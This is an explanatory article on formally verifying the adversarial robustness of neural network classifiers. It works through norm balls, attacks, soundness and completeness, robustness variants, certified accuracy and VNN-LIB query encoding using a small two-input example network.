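# Adversarial robustness as a verification property: proving that a classifier's output does not change within a norm ball

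## Classifiers, small perturbations and formal proof

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, and returns one of a fixed set of classes, such as "stop sign" or "refuse". Many classifiers are neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A network can classify new images very accurately and still change its answer when someone alters an image too slightly for a person to notice. A classifier is adversarially robust if such small alterations do not change its answer.

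Formal verification is the attempt to prove mathematically how a program behaves. It predates modern machine learning. Albarghouthi (2021) recounts in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that Alan Turing published a proof in 1949 that a small program computes factorials correctly. Turing could do this because the factorial has a mathematical definition. Nobody has a mathematical definition of a picture of a cat, so nobody can prove that a network recognises cats. Albarghouthi concludes that one has to settle for narrower properties, and robustness is the one that researchers have studied most. A robustness proof establishes that the network's answer stays the same near some input, but not that the answer is correct.

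### The network as a function

A neural network is a function from one vector (a list of numbers) to another. For example, each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, is a grid of 28 × 28 pixels, so the input is a vector of 784 brightness values. The output is ten scores, one per digit, and the classifier returns the digit with the highest score. Many networks first convert the scores to probabilities, but this keeps their order, so the predicted digit is the same.

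Between input and output come the layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants, and applies a simple non-linear function to every number that results. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, write layer i as x_i = σ(W_i x_{i−1} + B_i), where W_i holds the weights, B_i the constants, and σ is the non-linear function. For σ they follow common practice in verification and take the ReLU, or rectified linear unit:

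ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A ReLU passes a positive number through unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. Without a nonlinear function like this, any stack of layers would reduce to a single linear formula. With ReLUs, the network is piecewise linear, which means the input space divides into regions, and within each region no ReLU switches between on and off, so the network is a linear formula there. Verification begins after training has chosen the weights, when they no longer change.

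Real networks are far too large to follow by hand, so the example from here on is a network with two inputs, two ReLUs and two classes, A and B:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- score of A = 1
- score of B = h1 + h2

The score of A is always 1, so B wins wherever h1 + h2 is greater than 1. At the input (0, 0), both ReLUs output 0, so A wins by 1 to 0. The margin is the score of the expected class minus the highest score of any other class. Here it is 1.

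Moving both inputs up by 0.6 changes the class from A to B. At (0.6, 0.6), h1 = ReLU(1.2) = 1.2 and h2 = ReLU(0) = 0, so B scores 1.2 against 1 for A and the margin is −0.2. A move of the same size in the opposite direction, to (−0.6, −0.6), leaves the class at A, because both ReLUs output 0 and the margin is the same as at the start.

### Four ways to measure a small change

Whether (0.6, 0.6) counts as close to (0, 0) depends on the measure of distance. Four are in common use.

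| Distance | How to compute it | From (0, 0) to (0.6, 0.6) | Ball of radius 1 around (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | the largest change to any single input | 0.6 | a square with sides of length 2 |
| L2 | the straight-line distance | about 0.85 | a disc |
| L1 | the sum of the changes, ignoring sign | 1.2 | a diamond with its corners on the axes |
| L0 | the number of inputs that change | 2 | the two axes, without end |

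A norm ball is the set of all inputs within a distance ε, the radius, of one fixed input. In two dimensions, with the same centre and radius, the L1 diamond fits inside the L2 disc, and the disc fits inside the L∞ square, touching it at the middle of each side. If the radius is 1 and the centre is the origin, the point (0.6, 0.6) lies in the disc and the square but outside the diamond. L0, which is not strictly a norm, limits how many coordinates can change, but not by how much. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, recommend it for describing the size of a patch on an image.

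Norm balls of the same radius differ more as the number of inputs grows. If every pixel of an MNIST image changes by ε, the L∞ distance is ε, the L2 distance is 28ε and the L1 distance is 784ε. A radius therefore cannot be interpreted without knowing the norm.

Most work on verification uses the L∞ norm. One attraction is that its ball is a box. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) expresses the ball as the condition that the change to each input lies between −ε and ε. These linear conditions suit the solvers that verification relies on.

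### Adversarial examples, and attacks that fail

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network misclassify it. They picked a wrong class, then minimised the network's error with respect to that class plus a penalty on the size of the change. They found a misclassified altered version of every sample they tried, on every network they studied, and called these images adversarial examples. An image that fooled one network often fooled others, including networks with a different architecture or different training data.

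*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) summarizes the finding that, on some datasets, people could not tell the altered images from the originals by eye. It also notes that linear classifiers have the same weakness, so depth is not the cause.

Classifiers are still vulnerable to small perturbations. In the experiments in *Learning to Verify* (2026), attacks aimed at a particular wrong class succeeded between 96.4% and nearly 100% of the time while staying within set L∞ or L2 limits.

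In one of the 2013 measurements, the network was 51% accurate on inputs with random noise but 0% accurate on adversarial examples, so testing with random noise can miss these failures. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as lying in "pockets" that random sampling hardly ever hits.

In this literature, an attack is a program that searches a ball for an adversarial example. If it finds one, anyone can confirm the result by running the network on that input and seeing the wrong class. A failed search does not prove that none exists, because it cannot try every point. A ball contains infinitely many points, and rounding to valid pixel values barely helps. If each of the 784 pixels can either keep its value or go up by one step, there are already 2^784 possible images, or roughly 10^236.

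A search can easily miss inputs that change the classifier's output. In the two-input network, class B covers about 9% of the L∞ ball of radius 0.6 around (0, 0), so the network would assign class A to all ten of ten random points from the ball almost four times in ten.

A cleverer attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), follows the slope of the scores. It takes repeated small steps in the direction that most increases the network's error, and moves the input back into the ball whenever a step leaves it. But PGD cannot move if it starts at (−0.3, 0). Both ReLUs receive −0.3 there and output 0, and a tiny change in any direction leaves them at 0, so the score of B is flat. It is flat over a quarter of the square. Restarting the attack from several random points helps in practice, but no number of restarts can prove that the classifier's output stays the same throughout the ball.

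Running an attack for longer does not prove robustness either. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) tracks the step at which each input first changes class during a 20-step PGD attack. In an ordinary network, most failures came at the first step. In a network whose training included adversarial examples, some inputs failed early and others only after many steps, so stopping at step five would have made the later failures look robust. Inputs that survive all 20 steps could also fail if the attack continued.

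Failed attacks have misled researchers about how robust a network is. A common defence is to generate adversarial examples with an attack, add them to the training data and train again. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues did this with the 2013 attack in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (2016). The new network was more robust than the old one when tested with that attack, but not when tested with a different search method. They describe the network as having "overfit" to the attack.

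Tjeng and colleagues list several published defences that looked successful until someone designed an attack specifically for them. Their exact solver also found adversarial examples that a strong gradient attack missed.

### What a proof has to cover

A test checks one input, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) puts the contrast, while a proof covers every input in a region. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give the general form of what verifiers prove:

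for every input x, if P(x) holds, then Q(f(x)) holds

Here f is the network, P is a condition on its input (the precondition) and Q is a condition on its output (the postcondition). A counterexample is an input that satisfies P but produces an output that violates Q. A verifier is a program that takes f, P and Q and tries either to prove the statement or to find a counterexample. For robustness, P requires x to lie in a norm ball around a fixed input, and Q requires the expected class to have the highest score.

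Robustness must hold for every input in the norm ball. Cordeiro and colleagues observe that almost none of these inputs appear in any dataset, so a network cannot learn robustness from data alone.

In the example network, let P be "x1 and x2 both lie between −0.6 and 0.6" and let Q be "A scores more than B". The statement that P implies Q is false, and (0.6, 0.6) is a counterexample. If the radius is reduced to 0.2, neither x1 + x2 nor x1 − x2 can exceed 0.4 anywhere in the smaller square, so h1 and h2 are each at most 0.4, and B scores at most 0.8. That is less than 1, so the class is A at every point in the square. A few lines of arithmetic prove this for infinitely many points without running the network.

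A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always settles whether the property holds. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines completeness as recognising every true property, which is equivalent for a sound verifier that always finishes. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a program that answers "don't know" to every question is sound.

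Useful incomplete verifiers do better than that, but they still sometimes return "don't know". They work with an overestimate of what the network can output over the ball, as the proof for radius 0.2 did when it let h1 and h2 reach their maximum together. If the whole overestimate satisfies Q, the property holds. Otherwise, the network may violate the property, or the overestimate may just be too loose. At radius 0.3, for example, the same argument gives a limit on B of 1.2, which is above 1 and so doesn't show whether the property holds.

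*Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) reports images for which PGD found no adversarial example and which the verifier used for comparison could not certify as robust.

A complete verifier can settle every question if it has enough time. Tjeng and colleagues note that under a time limit it behaves like an incomplete one and resolves only some questions, though a longer limit lets it resolve more. According to Meng and colleagues, designers usually have to give up soundness, completeness or a reasonable running time. Early tools gave up speed, while many later ones gave up completeness because an inconclusive result is less dangerous than a wrong one.

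### The first formal work on robustness

Researchers had verified very small networks, with at most 20 hidden nodes, by the early 2010s. Robustness became a target for formal methods a few years later, in three papers that appeared within ten months. Bastani and colleagues stated robustness at a point as a precise condition and translated the network into constraints, but to keep the problem tractable they searched only the linear region around the input. The result is an estimate, because an adversarial example may lie in the next region. (In the example network four regions meet at (0, 0), and in one of them B scores 0 throughout, so a search confined to that region would find nothing at any radius.)

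*Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) replaces the infinitely many points in the region with a finite set and searches that set exhaustively, layer by layer. This is reasonable for images, since pixels take whole-number values, but the strength of the guarantee depends on which points are chosen.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) removed both restrictions with a solver that handles ReLUs directly and also covers the gaps between the points. They applied it to prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs, and tested robustness around five inputs at radii from 0.01 to 0.1. The solver returned an adversarial input at some radii and proved that none exists at others.

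## The property and its variants

Local robustness requires a classifier to give the same class to every input in the norm ball around one fixed input. Write f for the network, x̂ for the fixed input, c for the class to keep and f_j(x) for the score of class j at x. For an image whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, local robustness at radius ε is the statement:

for every x, if ‖x − x̂‖∞ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x_i ≤ 1 for every pixel i, then f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every class j other than c

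Authors write this formula in slightly different ways, and some of the differences decide whether a given network satisfies it.

### The formula, part by part

The words "for every x" range over the ball while x̂ stays fixed. A test set of 10,000 images therefore gives 10,000 separate properties, and a network may satisfy one and violate the next. (Global robustness, which covers all pairs of nearby inputs, is a different requirement.)

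The expression ‖x − x̂‖∞ is the L∞ distance between x and x̂. Authors often write the radius as a multiple of 1/255, which is one step of an 8-bit pixel value, so a radius of 8/255 lets each value change by up to eight steps. Robustness at one radius implies robustness at every smaller radius, because the smaller ball lies inside the larger one.

The condition 0 ≤ x_i ≤ 1 clips the ball to valid images. A black pixel has the value 0, so without clipping, the ball would include images in which that pixel is darker than black, and a verifier could return one of these impossible images as a counterexample. Cordeiro and colleagues give robustness specifications in two languages, Vehicle and CAISAR, and both keep pixels in their valid range. Clipping can make a false property true. If the valid inputs of the example network ran only from −0.4 to 0.4, B could never score more than 0.8, and A would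 win throughout the ball around (0, 0), whatever its radius.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) defines robustness with a strict inequality, f_c(x) > f_j(x), so a tie counts as a failure. Others write argmax f(x) = c, where argmax picks the class with the highest score. The result of a tie then depends on the software, which often returns the tied class that comes first in its list.

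The class c can be either the true label of x̂ or the class that the network predicts for x̂. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) uses the true label, while *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) uses the prediction. The two versions are equivalent if the network classifies x̂ correctly. If it misclassifies x̂, the true-label version is false at every radius, including 0, because x̂ belongs to its own ball. The prediction version can still be true, and a proof of it then shows that the network gives the same wrong answer throughout the ball.

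Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, prefer to compare the network's answer at x with the true class of x. Suppose x̂ is an untidy 7 that a small change turns into a genuine 9. A network that reads both digits correctly violates the other two versions. All three versions agree if the network is right at x̂ and the true class stays the same throughout the ball. The version that Diochnos and colleagues prefer is hard to apply because, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out, true labels for the altered inputs are usually unavailable.

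### Robustness as a minimum margin

Class c has the highest score at x exactly when its margin at x is positive, so the property holds exactly when the margin is positive throughout the ball. The ball is closed and bounded and the network is continuous, so the margin has a minimum over the ball, and it is enough to check that this minimum is positive.

*The Verification Problem*, an online guide to the mathematics of verification, splits this property into a separate minimisation of f_c(x) − f_j(x) over the ball for each wrong class j, so an MNIST image needs nine minimisations. The network is robust if every minimum is positive. A negative minimum means a counterexample exists, and a minimum of exactly 0 means a tie.

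For the example network at (0, 0), the margin of A is 1 − (h1 + h2). Finding its minimum means finding the largest value of h1 + h2 on the square where x1 and x2 lie between −ε and ε. There are four cases:

- Both ReLUs are off, and the sum is 0.
- Only h1 is on, and the sum is x1 + x2, which is at most 2ε.
- Only h2 is on, and the sum is x1 − x2, which is at most 2ε.
- Both are on, and the sum is (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2x1, which is at most 2ε.

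The sum is at most 2ε, which it reaches at the corner (ε, ε). The minimum margin is therefore 1 − 2ε, which is positive when ε is below 0.5. At ε = 0.5, A and B tie along the whole right-hand edge of the square. The exact radius is 0.5 in the sense that the strict property holds at every smaller radius and fails at 0.5.

The L2 and L1 radii are also 0.5, because the disc and the diamond lie inside the square, and the point (0.5, 0), where the classes tie, is 0.5 from the origin in all three norms.

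The earlier, rougher argument proves robustness only for ε below 0.25, because it assumes that h1 and h2 can reach their maximums at the same point. But h1 is largest at (ε, ε) and h2 at (ε, −ε).

For a larger network, binary search can find the radius. Each step tests the radius halfway between one that is known to work and one that is known to fail, then keeps the half that contains the answer. With a complete verifier and enough time, the search converges to the exact radius. With an incomplete verifier, it finds the largest radius that the verifier can prove, which may be much smaller, as 0.25 is here.

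### Four definitions of robustness

Researchers have also used "robust" for properties that do not involve the class. Casadio and colleagues collected four definitions of robustness and traced each to a way of training networks.

| Property | What must hold at every x in the ball |
|---|---|
| Classification robustness | the true class has the highest score |
| Strong classification robustness | the probability of the true class is above a threshold η |
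| Standard robustness | ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ |
| Lipschitz robustness | ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ L‖x − x̂‖ |

Classification robustness is the property defined above, with the true label as the class to keep. Strong classification robustness uses the probability of the true class instead of argmax, because training requires a usable gradient and argmax has none. Standard robustness limits how much the outputs can change, and Lipschitz robustness limits that change relative to the change in the input.

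Casadio and colleagues advise against the two classification properties where possible. If two training images have different labels and their L∞ distance is at most 2ε, the image halfway between them lies in both balls. It would need two classes at once, so no classifier can satisfy the property around both images. They accept, though, that classification robustness is the easiest of the four to interpret, since ε is its only parameter. Choosing L requires knowing how much the outputs can reasonably change for a given change in the pixels, and in most domains nobody knows this. According to *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025), most work on verification still checks classification robustness.

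### Which properties imply which

**Strong classification and classification.** If the true class has a probability above 0.5, no other class can have a higher one. Strong classification robustness therefore implies classification robustness when η is above 0.5, the condition that Casadio and colleagues give. With the strict inequality in the table, η = 0.5 is also enough. The implication fails below 0.5. With η = 0.4, for example, the true class could have a probability of 0.45 while another class has 0.55. The converse also fails, because with ten classes the most probable class can have a probability only slightly above 0.1.

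Lipschitz robustness with constant L implies standard robustness with δ = Lε, because the outputs change by at most L times the distance from x̂, and that distance is at most ε. The converse fails for any L chosen in advance, because standard robustness allows the whole change δ to occur arbitrarily close to x̂. For example, a network whose output climbs steeply enough from 0 to δ beside x̂ and then stays flat satisfies standard robustness but violates the Lipschitz inequality for that L.

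Every ReLU network satisfies Lipschitz robustness for some L. The network is continuous and has finitely many linear pieces, each with a finite steepest slope, and the largest of these slopes is a value of L that works everywhere. For the example network, L = 2 is enough when both distances use the L∞ norm. Casadio and colleagues state that some models satisfy standard robustness but do not satisfy Lipschitz robustness for any L, since one can always move x close enough to x̂ to break the inequality. This argument fails for ReLU networks because the output change within one piece shrinks in proportion to the distance.

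The claim does hold for functions that jump at x̂ or become infinitely steep there, as √|x| does at x̂ = 0. Within 0.01 of 0, this function changes by at most 0.1, so it satisfies standard robustness with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1. But the ratio of output change to input change is 1/√|x|, which grows without limit as x approaches 0.

Casadio and colleagues conclude that neither standard robustness nor classification robustness implies the other. Their example is an image that a network classifies as a 7 with a probability of 51%. If a small change to the image raises this to 91%, the class stays the same but the output changes a lot. If a small change lowers it to 49% and the class becomes 9, the output barely changes.

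The two properties can be connected through the margin at x̂. Suppose that the network classifies x̂ correctly with margin m and that L∞ measures the change in the outputs. Under standard robustness, the score of the true class falls by at most δ and the score of any other class rises by at most δ, so the margin shrinks by at most 2δ. The class is therefore safe if m is greater than 2δ. If m is 2δ or less, there is no guarantee, because the leading score could fall by m/2 while its rival rises by m/2, which produces a tie. (If L2 measures the output change, the class is safe when m exceeds √2 δ.)

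In the example network, m is 1, so δ must be below 0.5. The outputs move by up to 2ε, so this argument proves robustness only for ε below 0.25. The true radius is twice as large because the argument allows for a fall in A's score, which in fact never changes.

### Taking confidence into account

Classification robustness does not distinguish between low-confidence and high-confidence wrong answers. In *Verifying rich robustness properties for neural networks*, Afzal, Akshay and Gupta (2025) proposed verifying properties that make this distinction. A revised version appeared in February 2026 as *Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, with Blaise Genest as an additional author.

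They define confidence with the softmax function, the usual way to convert scores to probabilities: raise e to the power of each score, then divide by the sum of the results. Their variants, which refer to the network's own prediction at x̂, require the following at every x in the ball:

- **Relaxed robustness:** the network keeps its class, or its confidence in the new class is below a threshold τ.
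- **Strong robustness:** if the confidence at x̂ is at least τ1, the network keeps its class with confidence above a lower threshold τ2.
- **Smoothness:** the confidence in the original class changes by less than τ.
- **Top-k robustness:** the k classes with the highest scores are the same k classes as at x̂.

One of their examples is a photograph of a horse that a network classified correctly with 85.64% confidence. A change of at most 16/255 per pixel made the network classify it as a deer, but with only 24.13% confidence. The verifier proved that no image in the ball is misclassified with 80% confidence or more, so the network satisfies relaxed robustness there but violates ordinary local robustness. In the opposite failure, a change of the same size to a photograph of a ship left the label correct but cut the network's confidence from 96.17% to 22.21%.

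In the example network, A has 73% confidence at (0, 0). With τ = 80%, relaxed robustness holds until B leads A by ln 4, or about 1.39. B's largest possible lead is 2ε − 1, so the radius is about 1.19 instead of 0.5. With τ1 = 70% and τ2 = 60%, strong robustness requires A to lead by more than ln 1.5, or about 0.41, and the radius falls to about 0.30.

Ordinary local robustness implies relaxed robustness. Strong robustness implies ordinary robustness only if the confidence at x̂ reaches τ1. Below that threshold, strong robustness holds automatically, so it guarantees nothing. Smoothness is standard robustness applied to a single output. Top-1 robustness is ordinary robustness, while top-2 robustness allows the two leading classes to swap.

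Most verifiers handle linear conditions, but softmax is not linear, so Afzal and colleagues replace "confidence below 80%" with "the highest score leads the next by less than ln 4". If the lead is g, the confidence cannot exceed 1/(1 + e^(−g)), because this formula includes only the top two classes and any others can only lower the confidence. Proving the linear condition therefore proves the original one. A counterexample to the linear condition may still satisfy the original, because with ten classes a lead of ln 4 is compatible with a confidence as low as 31%.

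### How often the property holds

Each of these properties concerns one input, so describing a whole network requires a measure over many inputs. Casadio and colleagues define three. *Constraint satisfaction* is the share of inputs for which the property holds throughout the ball. *Constraint security* is the share for which a chosen attack finds no violation. *Constraint accuracy* is the share of randomly sampled points that satisfy the property, averaged over the inputs.

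The three measures can differ widely at a single input. For the example network at (0, 0) with radius 0.6, constraint satisfaction is 0, because (0.6, 0.6) is a counterexample. Constraint accuracy is about 0.91, the share of the square where the network predicts A. Constraint security is 1 if the attack is PGD started at (−0.3, 0), because it cannot move from there. Random sampling would soon find a violation that this attack misses, although attacks are usually far better at finding violations in high dimensions. Casadio and colleagues found that random points satisfied standard robustness 100% of the time and strong classification robustness more than 98% of the time, and they set constraint accuracy aside as deceptive.

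They measured constraint satisfaction with Marabou, a successor to the verifier Reluplex, on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothes, and on ten classes of German traffic signs from the GTSRB dataset. For each dataset they trained one network normally and three others, each with an added penalty for violating one of the properties. Each network had two layers, and they cut the first layer from 100 ReLUs to 30 so that Marabou could handle the networks. They used 200 test images and L∞ distances, with ε = 0.1, δ = 10 and L = 10. The table gives the percentage of images for which each property held.

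| Dataset and property checked | Ordinary training | Trained for strong classification | Trained for standard | Trained for Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, classification | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 34.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, standard | 0.5 | 1.0 | 65.8 | 100.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Lipschitz | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GTSRB, classification | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| GTSRB, standard | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.0 | 97.0 |
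| GTSRB, Lipschitz | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Training for the Lipschitz property worked best, even for the other properties. On Fashion-MNIST it raised classification robustness from 1.5% of the images (3) to 34% (68). Casadio and colleagues note that their theory does not predict this. The gap between 100% standard robustness and 34% classification robustness is less surprising, because δ = 10 guarantees an unchanged class only where the margin exceeds 20.

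No network satisfied the Lipschitz property on any image. Casadio and colleagues take this as a sign that the property was not yet feasible for solvers like Marabou, but their settings also made it much stricter than standard robustness. With L = 10, the outputs can change by at most 10 × 0.1 = 1 at the edge of the ball, whereas standard robustness with δ = 10 allows a change of 10. Setting L = 100 would have matched that limit at the edge.

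Training for strong classification robustness hardly helped. One reason may be that the threshold was 0.52, but these networks output scores between −100 and 100 rather than probabilities, so a class can score above 0.52 without having the highest score.

### Certified accuracy

The usual measure today is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and a verifier proves robust at a stated radius. Melis and colleagues report it beside ordinary accuracy and the share that survives AutoAttack, a strong attack. They first train a "teacher" network on adversarial examples, then train a "student" of the same design to imitate the teacher while keeping its own outputs easy to bound. Some of their results, in percent:

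| Dataset and L∞ radius | Network | Correct | Survives attack | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | teacher | 99.47 | 98.97 | about 0 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | student | 99.25 | 98.55 | 98.53 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | teacher | 88.67 | 72.41 | about 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | student | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | teacher | 73.55 | 41.99 | about 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | student | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 |

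CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The MNIST teacher and student resist attack about equally well, but the verifier could prove almost nothing about the teacher. The "about 0" means it failed to verify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds. The teacher may be robust on nearly all the images on which the attack failed, or on far fewer, because a failure to verify an image doesn't show that the teacher is fragile there.

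The true share of robust inputs lies between the share proved robust and the share that survives attack, since a successful attack shows that an input is not robust, as *Cascading Robustness Verification* also notes. For the CIFAR-10 student at radius 2/255, that share is between 65.08% and 68.39%. Gaining this certainty lowers the student's ordinary accuracy by more than nine points.

Certified accuracy means little without its norm and radius. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) limit their networks' Lipschitz constant to make proofs easier. In *LipNeXt*, they report L2 results on CIFAR-10 for a network with 256 million parameters, which classifies 85.0% of the images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 73.2% at radius 36/255, 58.8% at 72/255 and 43.3% at 108/255. These figures cannot be ranked against those of Melis and colleagues because the L2 and L∞ balls contain different images. An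 L2 ball of radius 36/255 includes images in which a single value changes by 36/255, which an L∞ ball of radius 2/255 excludes. But that L∞ ball includes images in which all 3,072 values change by 2/255, and these are at an L2 distance of about 111/255, outside all three L2 balls.

The share of images proved robust can also vary greatly between networks with nearly equal accuracy. Le and Cao trained ten networks on MNIST that differed only in their random seed, stopping each at about 99.4% accuracy. They then ran a leading verifier on 100 images, with a limit of five minutes per image. At an L∞ radius of 0.007, the verifier proved robustness for 54.3% of the images on average. The standard deviation between networks was 28.9 percentage points, compared with 0.057 points for accuracy. Some of the spread may come from how hard each network is to verify, since an image that ran out of time counts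 the same as one with a counterexample.

Le and Cao also examined 11 papers that report improvements in certified robustness. None gave confidence intervals, and the largest improvement was 9.85 points. Le and Cao's own measure differs slightly from certified accuracy. It uses the network's prediction as the reference instead of the true label, so it can count a misclassified image as robust. This hardly matters on MNIST, where the networks make few errors, but it could matter more in their repeat of the experiment on images of frost on Mars, where the networks were only about 84% accurate.

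A single percentage at one radius also does not show how close the other inputs came to being robust. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman et al. (2025) instead study how the critical ε, the largest radius at which the network is robust around an input, is distributed across inputs. In most cases, training on adversarial examples significantly improved this distribution on both training and test data. For some of the larger networks, however, complete verification took so much computation that they could locate the critical ε only roughly.

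## Turning the property into a question for a solver

No program can check every input in a ball one by one, so solvers test the negation of local robustness, which states that the ball contains a counterexample. If a solver proves that there is none, the property holds.

### Negating the property

The negation of "for every x, if P(x) holds, then Q(f(x)) holds" is "there is an x for which P(x) holds and Q(f(x)) does not". For robustness, Q requires class c to score higher than every other class, and a single rival is enough to break it. The negated property is therefore:

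there is an x in the ball such that f_j(x) ≥ f_c(x) for at least one class j other than c

Negating the property turns the strict inequality into ≥, so a tie counts as a counterexample. It also turns "every other class" into "at least one other class", which gives one case per rival class. An MNIST image of a 7 has nine cases, one for each other digit. A solver can check them in a single query, joined by "or", or in nine separate queries. With separate queries, the network is robust only if none of the nine has a solution.

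Joining the cases with "and" would be a mistake. The solver would then look for an image on which all nine rivals score at least as high as the 7, and ruling that out would prove only that 7 never has the lowest score. Mistakes like this are easy to make because people who write queries in the usual language have to negate the property by hand, as Cordeiro and colleagues point out.

### What the answers mean

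Solvers report results in terms from logic, where a set of constraints is satisfiable if some assignment of values meets all of them.

| Answer | Meaning | Example network at (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| sat | some input meets every constraint, so the property is false | radius 0.6, with (0.6, 0.6) as a counterexample |
| unsat | no input meets every constraint, so the property is true | radius 0.4 |
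| unknown | the solver stopped without settling the matter | radius 0.4, if the solver uses only the rough bound, which limits B to 1.6 |
| timeout | time ran out first | any radius, if the limit is too short |

An answer of "unsat" proves that the classifier is robust within the ball. At radius 0.5 the answer is "sat", because A and B tie at (0.5, 0).

A "sat" answer normally comes with the counterexample, which is easy to check, but an "unsat" answer is only as reliable as the solver's method. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes one entrant, SobolBox, that estimates the range of a network's outputs using samples and optimisation. SobolBox returns "unsat" if the estimated range contains no violation, but this is not a proof because the true range may be wider.

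The competition awards 10 points for a correct "sat" or "unsat", nothing for "unknown", a timeout or a crash, and −150 for a wrong answer. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. When two solvers disagree, the one that answered "sat" has to produce a valid counterexample.

A query can also be unsatisfiable because of a mistake in its constraints. If a typo sets a pixel's lower bound above its upper bound, no input meets the constraints, and a sound solver will return "unsat" whatever the network does.

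### A complete query

A solver needs two files, one for the network and one for the query. The network is usually in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a format that developers also use to move trained networks between frameworks. An ONNX file describes a graph whose nodes are operations and whose edges carry arrays of numbers. The example network needs three nodes: a matrix multiplication that computes x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, a ReLU, and a second matrix multiplication that computes score B as h1 + h2 and sets score A to a constant.

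The query is in VNN-LIB, whose syntax comes from SMT-LIB, an older language for logic solvers. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, set out the grammar of the current version. After an opening line with the version number, the query for the example network at radius 0.4 is:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [2]))

(assert (>= X[0] -0.4))
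(assert (<= X[0] 0.4))
(assert (>= X[1] -0.4))
(assert (<= X[1] 0.4))

(assert (>= Y[1] Y[0]))
```

Indices start at zero, so X[0] is x1, X[1] is x2, Y[0] is the score of A and Y[1] is the score of B. Each operator comes before the things it compares. The first four assertions describe the ball, and the last negates the requirement that A wins. All five must hold at once. B scores at most 0.8 in this square and A always scores 1, so the right answer is "unsat".

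For the MNIST image of a 7, the last line would contain an "or" over nine comparisons, starting with `(>= Y[0] Y[7])`. At radius 0.1, a pixel of value 0.02 would have bounds of 0 and 0.12 after clipping.

### Norm balls as constraints

Four simple inequalities describe the ball in this query because the norm is L∞. Other norms need different constraints, shown here for a ball of radius ε around (0, 0).

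| Norm | Constraint in two dimensions | With n inputs |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | −ε ≤ x1 ≤ ε and −ε ≤ x2 ≤ ε | 2n linear inequalities |
| L1 | x1 + x2, x1 − x2, −x1 + x2 and −x1 − x2 are all at most ε | 2^n linear inequalities, or 2n + 1 with n extra variables |
| L2 | x1² + x2² ≤ ε² | one quadratic inequality |
| L0, radius 1 | x1 = 0 or x2 = 0 | one case for each choice of inputs that may change |

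The L1 ball can be described by linear inequalities, but this takes one for each combination of signs, or 2^784 for an MNIST image. The usual remedy is to add a variable t_i for each input, require the change to that input to lie between −t_i and t_i, and require the t_i to add up to at most ε. VNN-LIB 2.0 has variables only for the inputs, outputs and hidden values of networks, so a query cannot declare the t_i. One workaround is to put a linear layer in front of the network that takes increases u_i and decreases v_i as inputs and passes x̂ + u − v to the original network. The query then requires every u_i and v_i to be at least 0 and their total to be at most ε.

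The L2 ball can be written as a single quadratic inequality, which VNN-LIB 2.0 can express because the language includes multiplication. But many solvers cannot handle that inequality. Marabou, for example, supports only linear constraints, as Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues note in *Vehicle*. Such solvers can still prove robustness over the L∞ ball of the same radius, which contains the L2 ball. However, a counterexample near a corner of the L∞ ball lies outside the L2 ball, so it does not disprove robustness over the L2 ball.

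### Changing a few pixels

In an L0 ball of radius 5, any five pixels of an image can take any valid value. For a fixed choice of five pixels, the set of allowed images is a box, which any L∞ solver can handle. But a 28 × 28 image has about 2.4 × 10^12 choices of five pixels.

Earlier verifiers reduced this number with covering designs, which are collections of larger pixel sets in which every group of five lies inside at least one set. Proving that the network is robust when all the pixels in a large set may change also proves it for every group of five in that set. If the proof fails, the verifier splits the set into smaller ones.

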